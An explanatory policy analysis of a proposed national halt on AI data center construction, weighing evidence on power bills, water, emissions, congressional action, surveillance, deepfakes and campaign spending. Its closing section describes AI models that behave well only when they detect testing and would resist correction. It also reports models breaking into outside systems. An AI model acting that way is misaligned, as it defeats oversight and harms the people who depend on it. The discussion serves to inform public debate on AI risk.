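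The size of that effect is doubtful. Their measure of capacity is essentially logarithmic, so a doubling raises it by 0.69, not 1, and the fall for each doubling should be about 2.4 percent. When they used only data from 2019 to 2024, the estimated effect was half as large, which would make the total fall for those years about 3 percent. A plain comparison within states over time showed almost no effect.

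The highway plan is also an imperfect instrument. States with a lot of highway per person are usually large and sparsely populated, which could affect electricity prices in other ways, such as through cheap land for wind farms. The study is fairly good evidence that data centers caused no large national increase in electricity prices before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered bills.

Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) compared electricity prices before and after a data center opened with prices in similar places that had none. One of them, Shon Hiatt, describes the results in NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from a think tank that blames higher rates partly on wind and solar power. On the California grid, a new data center raised the charge for congested power lines at its connection point by $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour. Across 55 wholesale price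 zones elsewhere, it raised the total price by $3.44. But a doubling of a utility's data center capacity was associated with a rise of only 0.62 percent in household prices, or less than $1 a month. The researchers call this last result an association because fast-growing areas may have rising prices for other reasons.

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026), published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives a larger estimate. It linked the arrival of data centers from 2010 to 2024 to an average rise of 2.1 percent in household rates and to higher infrastructure investment by utilities. Rates rose less where the data centers made better use of existing equipment, as the fixed-cost argument predicts.

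Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, examined 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimate that data centers explain about 4 percent of the rise in household power prices between 2020 and 2025, and 15 percent of the rise for industrial customers, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. They linked price increases to colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses, but found none from the big technology companies' own sites. If that holds up, it is a problem for the sponsors, who aimed their criticism at the big companies.

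Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University compared electricity bills that households reported to the Census Bureau. In his first comparison, homes in ZIP codes with a data center paid $2.09 a month more, on an average bill of $164. The difference fell to $0.90 when he compared areas that had similar bills before the data center opened, and it was too small to distinguish from chance. He also found no clear effect across whole utility territories, the level at which regulators set rates.

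| Study | Data | Effect on household electricity prices |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 48 states, 2015–2024 | Down 3.5% per doubling of capacity, as published |
| USC | Utilities, 2015–2025 | Up 0.62% per doubling of capacity |
| Meeks and colleagues | Utilities, 2010–2024 | Up 2.1% after data centers arrive |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | Up 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 4% of the total rise |
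| Garimella | ZIP codes in 24 states, 2014–2024 | No clear effect |

These results are all far below 267 percent. They are also well below the 30 to 40 percent that James Fishback, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, blamed on data centers in February.

### Why region and period matter

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers studied different places and periods. Beer and colleagues note that Texas and Virginia, where demand grew most, had the smallest rate increases, while California and New York had the largest even though demand there fell. California's utilities were paying for wildfire protection. According to the same report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center, found a similar pattern in 2026 except in PJM. McCullough notes that the laboratory lists equipment costs, an aging grid and clean energy requirements among the causes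 of rate increases.

PJM differs because most of its utilities buy capacity at auction. In many other states, utilities own their power plants and recover the actual cost of running them, so a shortage doesn't raise the price paid to every plant at once. The MIT results fit this explanation, with larger effects in states where utilities buy from competing producers. Virginia belongs to PJM, but its main utility owns many power plants, which protects customers from part of the auction price.

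The period studied matters at least as much, because most of these studies stop at the end of 2024 and PJM's higher price took effect in June 2025. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review that Google's charity supported, finds that average prices roughly followed inflation from 2019 to 2024 and rose faster than inflation in 2025. Garimella summed up his answer as "Mostly Not. Yet." The data centers in his sample were mostly ordinary ones from before the AI boom.

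*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) tracks counties from 2010 to 2024 and finds that generating capacity responds about three years after the first data centers arrive. Prices could therefore rise for a few years and ease once new plants open. This would help explain why Watten and colleagues found no immediate effect on prices but a fall over a longer period. They warn, though, that gas turbines are on back order, transformers are scarce and solar panels face high tariffs. If new power costs more than existing power, their result could reverse.

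The Dallas Fed model gives a rough idea of how much bills could rise. If supply is 30 to 50 percent of a bill, a wholesale increase of 6.9 percent adds about 2 to 3.5 percent, which is close to the MIT estimate. Kay and colleagues expect the wholesale effect to reach 12.3 percent by 2028, which would add roughly 4 to 6 percent. Forecasts for Virginia are higher. Putterman cites a 2025 projection of 25 percent there by 2030, but the passage quoted in *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills*, an article from the conservative think tank AEI, describes an increase in costs and does not mention household bills, so costs and bills may have been confused again.

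Two studies disagree about which utilities' customers have faced price increases. The USC study found increases mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, and none at the investor-owned utilities that serve most Americans. Meeks and colleagues found an increase of 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). It is unclear why the results differ. The difference matters for fairness because cooperatives mostly serve rural areas. A study from November found that poorer, rural households bear a disproportionate share of the costs, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers*.

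Ocasio-Cortez had a reasonable case about the PJM region, where data centers have probably added more than $10 a month to many bills. Nationally, most of the 42 percent increase has other causes.

### One second of electricity

Another comparison from the March news conference equated the electricity a data center uses in one second with the electricity used by 100,000 households. This confuses power, the rate at which something uses electricity, with energy, the amount it uses over a period. Putterman reports that the 100,000 figure comes from the International Energy Agency's estimate of a typical AI data center's annual electricity use.

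A site that uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes over a year also does so over an hour or a second, so specifying a second adds drama but no information. A site drawing 120 megawatts uses about 33 kilowatt-hours in one second (120,000 kilowatts ÷ 3,600), roughly what one American home uses in a little over a day.

If a listener takes the comparison to mean that a data center uses in one second what 100,000 homes use in a year, it overstates the data center's consumption by a factor of about 31.5 million, the number of seconds in a year. At that rate, the data center would use the country's entire annual electricity supply in little more than an hour. The correct figure is still large, and the agency expects the largest sites under construction to use 20 times as much electricity as the typical one.

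### Water: small nationally, large in some towns

Data centers use water directly when it evaporates in their cooling systems, and indirectly when power plants use it to generate electricity for them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report on data center energy put direct use at about 17 billion gallons in 2023 and indirect use at about 211 billion, including evaporation from the reservoirs of hydroelectric dams. These are still the best national figures, though both kinds of use have certainly grown since.

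Data centers evaporated about 47 million gallons of water a day through direct use, equal to about 0.1 percent of the roughly 39 billion gallons that American public water systems supply daily. Indirect use was 12 times larger, but much of it occurred in distant rivers and reservoirs that neighbors would not connect with the data centers.

Putterman puts the daily water use of a typical medium-sized site at between 300,000 and 500,000 gallons, roughly what 1,000 households use, while a large one can take 5 million, enough for a city of 50,000 people. Recent agreements with water suppliers allow up to 8 million gallons a day. The word "typical" is questionable, because about 155 sites using 300,000 gallons a day would account for the national total. The United States has several thousand data centers, so most must use far less.

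In a few places, data centers use a large share of the local water. Google's data centers in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, took more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. In Newton County, Georgia, Meta's data center uses around a tenth of the county's water. A couple living next to it blamed its construction for ruining their well, but Meta disputes their claim. Ocasio-Cortez appealed to this kind of experience at a House committee meeting in July, when she asked any member who wanted to live beside a data center to raise a hand (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *If Anyone Wants to Live Right Next to One*, 2026).

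Data centers strain water systems most on the hottest days, when cooling systems, lawns and farms all need the most water. A town has to size its pipes and treatment plants for those days. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and his colleagues project that by 2030 data centers could need between 697 million and 1.45 billion gallons a day at their peak, with the upper figure comparable to New York City's daily supply. Peak demand is a poor measure of how much water data centers would use over a year, but it shows how much a town might have to build.

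Companies can cut freshwater use by up to 70 percent by circulating the same water in a closed loop. But cooling with less water often takes more electricity, which increases water use at power plants and the load on the grid. The tradeoff can be worthwhile in a dry place with plenty of wind and solar power, which use almost no water.

### Emissions depend on the next power plant

Lawrence Berkeley's 2024 report also estimated that generating electricity for American data centers released about 61 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2023, or about 1 percent of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity that year, and the laboratory now projects 11.8 percent for 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. If the mix of power plants stayed the same, their emissions would reach about 160 million metric tons (61 × 11.8 ÷ 4.4), or more if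 total electricity use also grew.

The mix of power sources will probably change, and new demand can make it cleaner or dirtier. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants to supply Meta's site. If they ran at 80 percent of their 2.3-gigawatt capacity, they would release more than 5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. In Pennsylvania, a power company is restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island because Microsoft agreed to buy its output for 20 years.

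Data centers may also keep old coal plants open longer. In the Carnegie Mellon University projection that AEI quotes, more than 25 gigawatts of aging coal plants in the region around Virginia that would otherwise close keep running under current policies, largely to serve data centers. This effect is easy to miss because a company can truthfully report that it bought wind power while its demand keeps a coal plant running.

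Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center describe developers installing rows of inefficient gas-burning generators where utilities can't supply power fast enough. Elon Musk's xAI ran dozens of gas turbines beside its first large data center, in Memphis, before it had permits for them. People living nearby objected mainly to the smog-forming pollution, a problem separate from the turbines' effect on the climate.

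### The environmental groups' case for a halt

Food & Water Watch, which began the campaign for a national moratorium, blames data centers for high electricity rates, pressure on water supplies, lost farmland and climate change. Its *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026) also says that the industry caught local leaders "completely off guard". A county board that meets twice a month may have to judge a billion-dollar project with few staff and little information, and a pause would give it time to learn what the project involves before agreeing to it.

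The group seems to want more than a pause, though. Mitch Jones, its policy director, says nobody has yet determined "if – not how" the industry can operate without harming people. He supports the bill without granting its premise that the right laws would make new data centers acceptable.

The Center for Biological Diversity, another environmental group, projects that data centers could account for nearly half of the power-sector emissions that national climate targets allow, according to Noor. The share is so large partly because the targets require total emissions to fall steeply. At that level, data centers would leave only a little over half of the allowed emissions for everyone else if the country were to meet its targets, though their share of the sector's actual emissions could be smaller.

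The groups' case is weakest on electricity bills. Food & Water Watch blames data centers for "skyrocketing" rates across the country, but the national studies find little effect. The case is much stronger on gas plants, because a utility that builds one will want to run it for 30 or 40 years. Without a halt, Congress could pass a climate law in 2028 and still have to deal with every plant that companies had started by then.

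Critics reply that the groups blame data centers because they are the most visible possible cause, a point Beer and colleagues make about bills. NCEA argues that sites still in the planning stage can't have caused past price increases. That argument fails in PJM, where customers pay in advance for forecast demand through auctions. Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that proposed data centers have already raised prices there, even though growth in demand has been associated with lower prices nationally.

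Supporters of AI also say that it could reduce emissions elsewhere, for example by managing power grids better, but those savings are speculative and the gas plants are already under construction. A more serious objection is that a national halt could move data centers to countries with dirtier grids, where the same computing would release more carbon dioxide.

### Pledges, special rates and new power plants

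Ocasio-Cortez said in March that paying for power would not address AI's other harms. But if the aim is only to limit electricity bills, water use and emissions, several narrower remedies might work as well as a moratorium or better.

The technology companies' answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which seven of them signed at the White House in March 2026. More than 300 organizations have since joined, according to EconoTimes. Microsoft plans to seek rates that cover both its power and the related infrastructure. Anthropic has gone further and promised to cover any increase in consumers' prices that its data centers cause. The amount owed would depend on how that increase is calculated. Anthropic would owe nothing under Watten and colleagues' estimate, but the industry would owe billions under the PJM monitor's.

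Critics told The Guardian that nobody can enforce the pledge. Warren objects that the companies' promises don't specify who will pay for the lines and plants that connect their sites to the grid, according to the Miami Herald's *Elizabeth Warren sounds the alarm on AI's soaring power use*. State regulators can specify who pays for these.

Many already have. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 special rates for very large customers since 2018, and 30 of them date from 2025 or 2026. Common terms include minimum monthly payments, contributions to construction costs, exit fees and contracts of more than ten years. Suppose a utility builds lines that cost $30 million a year for a data center that expects to use 300 megawatts, and the site ends up using 100:

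- if it pays in proportion to its use, it covers $10 million and other customers cover $20 million;
- if it must pay for at least 80 percent of what it ordered, it covers $24 million and other customers cover $6 million.

These rates work well for power lines but can't solve the problem in PJM. Suppose existing customers need 100,000 megawatts of capacity, and 5,000 megawatts of new data centers push the auction price from $30 to $150 per megawatt-day. The data centers pay the full price for what they use, $750,000 a day. Existing customers pay an extra $12 million a day (100,000 × $120) for the same capacity as before. No one has shifted a cost onto them in the usual sense, which may be why E3 can find no evidence of subsidies and still attribute half of the price jump to growing demand.

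Only more supply or a lower peak would bring that price down. Requiring large users to bring new supply would therefore help more than a fairer rate, provided the power is really new. A company that signs a contract with an existing nuclear plant takes that power away from other customers. A rule that allowed any new source would also encourage more of the on-site gas generators that the Belfer Center describes, so Congress would have to require clean power to protect the climate as well as household budgets.

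Lowering peak demand is often quicker. Grids need their full capacity for only a few hours a year, and a data center that cut its use in those hours would need much less of that capacity. In September 2025, before she backed the moratorium, Ocasio-Cortez won House approval for a federal study of flexible electricity use by data centers, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Secures Department of Energy Study On Impact of AI Data Centers* (2025). A town or state can also limit how much water a site takes on the hottest days or require it to use treated wastewater.

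A halt would work faster than any of these in PJM. Demand forecasts would fall at once, and prices in the next auction would probably be lower. It would also prevent the construction of gas plants needed only for data centers. But it would do little for places that already have a problem, such as The Dalles and Newton County, where existing sites could keep using water as they do now.

A moratorium could raise bills in some places. If a utility has already built lines for data centers that never open, its other customers have to pay for those lines unless a contract makes the developer pay. Where the grid has spare capacity, a moratorium would also keep out data centers that could have shared the grid's fixed costs.

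Watten and colleagues, who reach the most favorable conclusion about data centers, write that regulators could avoid price increases by delaying new connections where equipment is scarce, or by charging data centers the extra cost of expanding the grid. Such a delay would apply only where supply was short and would end when new plants opened. The bill's moratorium would cover both northern Virginia and a windy county with surplus power, and would last until Congress had also passed laws on jobs, privacy and human survival.

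## Privacy, democracy and the charge that Congress was unprepared

Only Congress could end the halt, so its length would depend on whether Congress can write laws about AI. Sanders said in March that Congress was "totally unprepared". On June 22 he told the Senate that Congress had passed "not one significant piece of legislation" on the effects of AI (Congressional Record, 2026).

When Sanders called Congress unprepared, he seemed to mean that it lacked laws, expertise and urgency. The evidence that it lacked urgency is much better than the evidence that it lacked expertise.

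### The laws on the books in March 2026

Congress had passed several laws on AI before the news conference, though most concerned research or the government's own use of it. A 2020 law set up a national program to coordinate AI research, and a 2022 law required federal agencies to keep inventories of the AI systems they use.

The main exception was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025 after the House passed it 409 to 2. The law made it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. It also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal rule was not yet in force in March 2026. An older law against child sexual abuse material already covered realistic AI images of an identifiable child.

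Sanders' "not one" was therefore wrong if a law on sexual deepfakes counts as significant. He was close to right about the rest of his list. No federal law required companies to test a model before releasing it, restricted fake videos of candidates, or set rules for chatbots that befriend children. The country had no general privacy law either.

Members of Congress had tried to pass some of these measures. A House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not pass it. A Senate committee approved bills on deceptive AI in election advertising the same year, but they went no further.

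Attempts to stop the states from regulating AI failed as well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Republicans were trying again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they couldn't get the ban into that year's defense bill.

### The White House framework

On March 20, five days before the news conference, the White House sent Congress its own plan, the nonbinding National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It contains 27 recommendations on four pages, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). In earlier documents on AI, the White House had mostly set out strategy, but in this one it asked Congress for specific laws, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains.

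The White House mainly asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). States would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI, but would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children and their say over where data centers go. The White House also wanted faster permits for data centers and no "open-ended" liability for AI companies, according to Mollenkamp's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*. Existing agencies would handle oversight.

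*White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) lists some protections among the plan's priorities, including child safety and workforce readiness. But states had done most of the regulating so far. If Congress replaced their rules with a very light national standard, people in states such as California would have less protection than before.

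Republicans did not all agree on the details. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had published a draft bill that mostly followed the same priorities. It differed on copyright and on when AI developers should be liable, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

### What Congress has done since

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills. Several have made some progress.

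In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

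Two weeks later the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a bill that would make platforms remove deepfakes of people who had not licensed their likeness (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Under the bill, platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026).

Both chambers of Congress wanted to act on children's online safety but disagreed about how. At the end of June the House passed a package of bills on the issue by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package left out a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which senators considered essential. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, which also covered AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate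 Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Congress faced a harder test in September, when AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, including government websites. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess of about seven weeks until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The White House chose a voluntary accord, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors.

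By October, several kinds of safety law were under discussion. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, had already been proposed when Anthropic circulated its own draft. Anthropic's draft would let the government ask a court to block a model only if there was an imminent danger that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Safety advocates called this weaker than the FRONTIER Act (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds. Sanders' condition would instead put the burden on companies, which could release nothing until the government had approved it.

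The Democrats' victory in November upended the Republican plan to override state laws, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). It is unclear what will replace it. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is about to become Speaker, would not rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

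### Unprepared or divided?

The claim that Congress lacked expertise is the weakest part of the charge. Senators held nine private forums on AI in 2023 with company heads, researchers and critics. A bipartisan House task force of 24 members published 89 recommendations in December 2024. Its leader, Obernolte, has a graduate degree in AI. House Democrats set up another commission in December 2025. But the other 511 members of Congress didn't necessarily gain expertise from the task force's work, and Congress closed its own office for assessing technology in 1995.

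Sanders has much better evidence that Congress lacks urgency. On January 13, 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Victims could claim $150,000 in damages, or $250,000 if the images were linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. Ten months later the House had still not voted, and the media personality Paris Hilton, herself a victim, returned to the Capitol to ask for a vote (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill*).

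But much of the inaction comes from disagreement. Republican leaders and the White House had thought about AI rules, mostly wanted fewer of them, and worked hard to remove the ones that states had passed. "Divided" would describe Congress better than "unprepared". This affects the case for the bill because a halt would give Congress more time, which helps if it is merely slow, but it's less clear that more time would help members who already know what they think.

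### Surveillance: what is documented

Sanders quoted an 18-month-old remark by Larry Ellison about citizens "on their best behavior." Ellison made it at Oracle's meeting for financial analysts on September 12, 2024 (Oracle, 2024). According to 404 Media, he described cameras on police officers, cars and drones that would stream all day to Oracle's data centers, where AI would monitor the footage.

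In the longer quotation in Fortune (2025), Ellison began with the police and then turned to citizens. "Every police officer is going to be supervised at all times," he said, and AI would report any problem. Sanders quoted him accurately but left out the police, which makes the idea sound more one-sided than it was. Sanders also applied the idea to calls and messages, while Ellison was talking about cameras.

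The remark is more worrying in one respect because Ellison was speaking to investors about something his company might sell. Fortune (2024) took it as describing a business opportunity. Oracle did not answer the magazine's request to clarify what he meant.

Part of what Ocasio-Cortez said about immigration agents' current practices is well documented. Since 2025 agents have carried a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. The Department of Homeland Security lists the app in its AI inventory. In January 2026 a woman in Maine filmed an agent telling her that he was adding her to a database and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. The department denied having a database of domestic terrorists. The agent's threat is on video, but the claim that agents keep a list of protesters is an inference.

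She was least accurate about Palantir, which she accused of tracking everything Americans say and do and sending it to the government. Palantir's public contracts include a 2025 agreement with ICE, worth about $30 million, for a system that helps officers choose whom to deport, and an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. But Palantir mainly sells software that lets agencies connect and search records they already hold, and the company says it doesn't collect the data itself.

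Connecting records can do harm even if nobody collects anything new. Someone who gives an address to Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, expects it to be used for letters about health care. In 2025 the government agreed to give ICE access to Medicaid enrollees' personal data, so immigration officers could use the same address to find that person at home.

Ocasio-Cortez blamed such harms on the absence of federal law, but the Privacy Act of 1974 already forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. It has a broad exception for records relevant to authorized law enforcement, which an agency can try to use by calling a protest a law enforcement matter. Congress could narrow the exception with a bill of a page or two. Democrats have promised to investigate surveillance by Homeland Security and ICE when they take over in January, according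 to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

### Fake candidates

Sanders' fear of a fake recording just before an election has a precedent. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Biden won the primary easily. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on robocalls covered AI voices, and later fined the consultant behind the call $6 million.

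In the run-up to the 2026 midterms, some of the best-known fakes came from official campaigns. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published an AI video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, saying a line he had actually given to a news outlet. A month later Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, posted a fake video of Senator Jon Ossoff saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram, which Ossoff never said. Both videos appeared about a year before the vote, which left plenty of time to answer them.

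A late deepfake is very unlikely to have decided who controls Congress, because the Democrats won by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The effect on a single close race is harder to judge, since vote counts don't show what voters watched the night before. It is documented that campaigns now use deepfakes, but how much they change votes is mostly guesswork.

Sanders also worried that people would stop trusting real recordings, and the evidence for this is stronger than he suggested. In September 2025 Trump dismissed a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window as probably AI-generated, although his own staff had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

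A law against political deepfakes would also face a constitutional problem. More than half the states had passed one by 2025, but that August a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment. Congress would have to write such a law narrowly, perhaps by requiring labels in paid advertisements.

### Teenagers and AI companions

The 72 percent figure comes from a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 that Common Sense Media commissioned in spring 2025. It is the share who had used an AI companion at least once, while 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. General chatbots such as ChatGPT counted as companions if teenagers used them as digital friends.

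Sanders told reporters that 72 percent of teenagers had used AI "for companionship", which overstates the survey's finding. Only about a third of the teenagers said they had used AI companions for social interaction or relationships, and many others were curious or wanted entertainment. Among users, 80 percent spent more time with real friends than with AI. But a third of users had discussed something serious with an AI instead of a person, which is close to what Sanders fears for a struggling 13-year-old. One survey can't show whether using AI makes teenagers lonely or whether those who are already lonely use it more.

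### AI money in campaigns

Both sponsors attributed Congress's inaction mainly to money. Sanders put the amount at $150 million or more in March, and later wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the industry had "already spent more than $185 million". Three sources of money were known by the time of the news conference.

| Group | Main backers | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others | $125 million raised in 2025 | A light national standard in place of state laws |
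| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million | Friendly candidates in state elections |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million | Candidates who favor AI safeguards |

Leading the Future and Meta's groups together had $190 million, so Sanders' figures are about right for what opponents of strict rules had raised. The groups had not spent it all, and Leading the Future said it began 2026 with $70 million left. Meta's money was also meant for state legislatures, which leaves closer to $125 million for influencing Congress.

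The threat Sanders described was real too. When he spoke, Leading the Future was already campaigning against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Some of its ads attacked him for working at Palantir while the company worked for ICE, although one of Palantir's founders had helped fund Leading the Future.

Sanders' account leaves out the AI industry money spent in support of regulation. In North Carolina's primary in March, a super PAC linked to Public First Action spent more than $1 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, a challenger Sanders had endorsed. Anthropic, an AI company that wants regulation, had donated to Public First Action and so helped to defeat his candidate. Ocasio-Cortez's pledge to refuse "AI money" would cover Anthropic's donations as well as Meta's.

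Money explains at best part of why Congress does nothing. The privacy bill failed in 2022, three years before Leading the Future existed, although ordinary lobbying is much older. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed with the support of large technology companies. According to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026), Republican leaders in the House held back the DEFIANCE Act because they did not want Ocasio-Cortez, its sponsor there, to have a success before a possible run for president. That account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the Senate having already passed the bill.

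The industry's spending did not produce a friendly Congress in November either. Lau and colleagues reported that Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" for the paper their subpoenas would need. But investigating is easier than passing laws, and just a few nervous members can stop a bill.

### What a halt on building could change

A construction halt would barely affect the surveillance that Ocasio-Cortez described, because recognizing faces takes little compute. A program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, and looks for the closest list on file. Suppose the file holds 200 million faces:

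- comparing two lists takes about 1,000 calculations, so a full search takes 200 million × 1,000 = 200 billion;
- a modern AI chip can do at least 100 trillion calculations a second, so the arithmetic takes about 0.002 seconds.

Reading the file from memory takes longer than that, but a few servers would be enough, so ICE could keep scanning faces for years without a new data center.

Ellison's idea is different because it needs machines to watch video constantly. If one chip could watch 50 cameras, ten million cameras would need 200,000 chips. At a kilowatt each, they would draw 200 megawatts, more than a typical AI data center. A halt would make this surveillance compete with every other use of scarce chips, and might well make it too expensive. This is the only harm in this part of the sponsors' case for which stopping construction is a reasonably direct remedy.

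Deepfakes are at the other extreme, because anyone with a good home computer can download a free model and make one. Neither a halt nor federal approval of new products would remove the tools already in circulation. Rules for platforms and campaigns would do more. A halt also wouldn't shut down the AI companions that teenagers use, since the data centers they run on would stay open. If compute became scarce, companies might cut back their free services, which teenagers use most, but text chats use little compute and would probably be among the last to go.

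The lifting conditions could do more for children, since federal approval might depend on age checks or on how a chatbot responds when a user mentions suicide. California has required some of this without stopping construction. In September it passed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to keep crisis protocols, provide parental controls and submit to outside audits, according to Lau and colleagues. The conditions would help less with surveillance than they seem to, because products are approved before release, while much of the danger comes from how an agency later uses them and which records it connects.

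A halt could worsen the problem of money in politics. The $150 million that Sanders complained about is roughly 0.02 percent of the $670 billion that four companies planned to spend on data centers in 2026. If the law blocked that construction, the companies would have reason to spend far more on politics, and electing a majority that repealed the halt would probably cost them less than supporting the protections Sanders wants.

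## Human survival, and whether stopping construction would protect it

Sanders spent only a few sentences on human survival at the March news conference, but since August it has been the main reason for his proposals on AI. Choosing the wrong remedy would also matter more for this harm than for any other, because extinction is irreversible.

### How AI could threaten human survival

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The argument for taking it seriously doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. It has three steps:

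1. AI surpasses people at nearly every mental task, including the design of better AI.
2. Its makers cannot reliably control it.
3. It acts against human interests, and people are unable to stop it.

AI could quickly surpass people if AI systems took over building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Each generation might then produce the next one faster than human engineers could build or even check it.

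AI models are difficult to control because of how companies train them. Training adjusts a model's numbers until its outputs score well, but the score measures only what the model does during training and testing. Suppose one model never hacks into other computers, while another avoids hacking only when it detects a test. Both would get perfect scores, and the company may not learn which one it has until it gives the model real work.

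The last step is the most disputed. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gather resources and resist correction, even without being asked to. If it were also much better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion, it might succeed.

The danger requires all three steps, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI surpasses people, a 50 percent chance that its makers then can't control it, and a 25 percent chance that an uncontrolled system goes on to defeat humanity:

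- 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10 percent;
- if the last chance is 50 percent, the result is 20 percent;
- if the last chance is 1 percent, the result is 0.4 percent.

A person can therefore expect superhuman AI soon, doubt that anyone will control it well, and still think extinction very unlikely.

### What the sponsors' authorities said

Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent" chance that AI wipes out humanity is the only number for this danger in the bill's findings. In a June 2025 podcast interview, he called it "just gut", based on the idea that people are still the ones making AI and are fairly ingenious. He has also said that his own judgment would put the risk above 50 percent, but that he lowers it because other experts are less worried. Hinton is very well informed, but Congress can't tell from his estimate whether the true risk is 3 percent or 40. Even a 3 percent risk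 would be more than enough to justify strict rules.

Ocasio-Cortez relied on a weaker authority, Sam Altman's remark about the end of the world. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* reported the remark from an on-stage interview in 2015, when Altman ran the startup investor Y Combinator and had not yet co-founded OpenAI. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) described him as speaking "at least partially in jest". He was not only joking, since *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) noted that he said in the same interview that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were US president.

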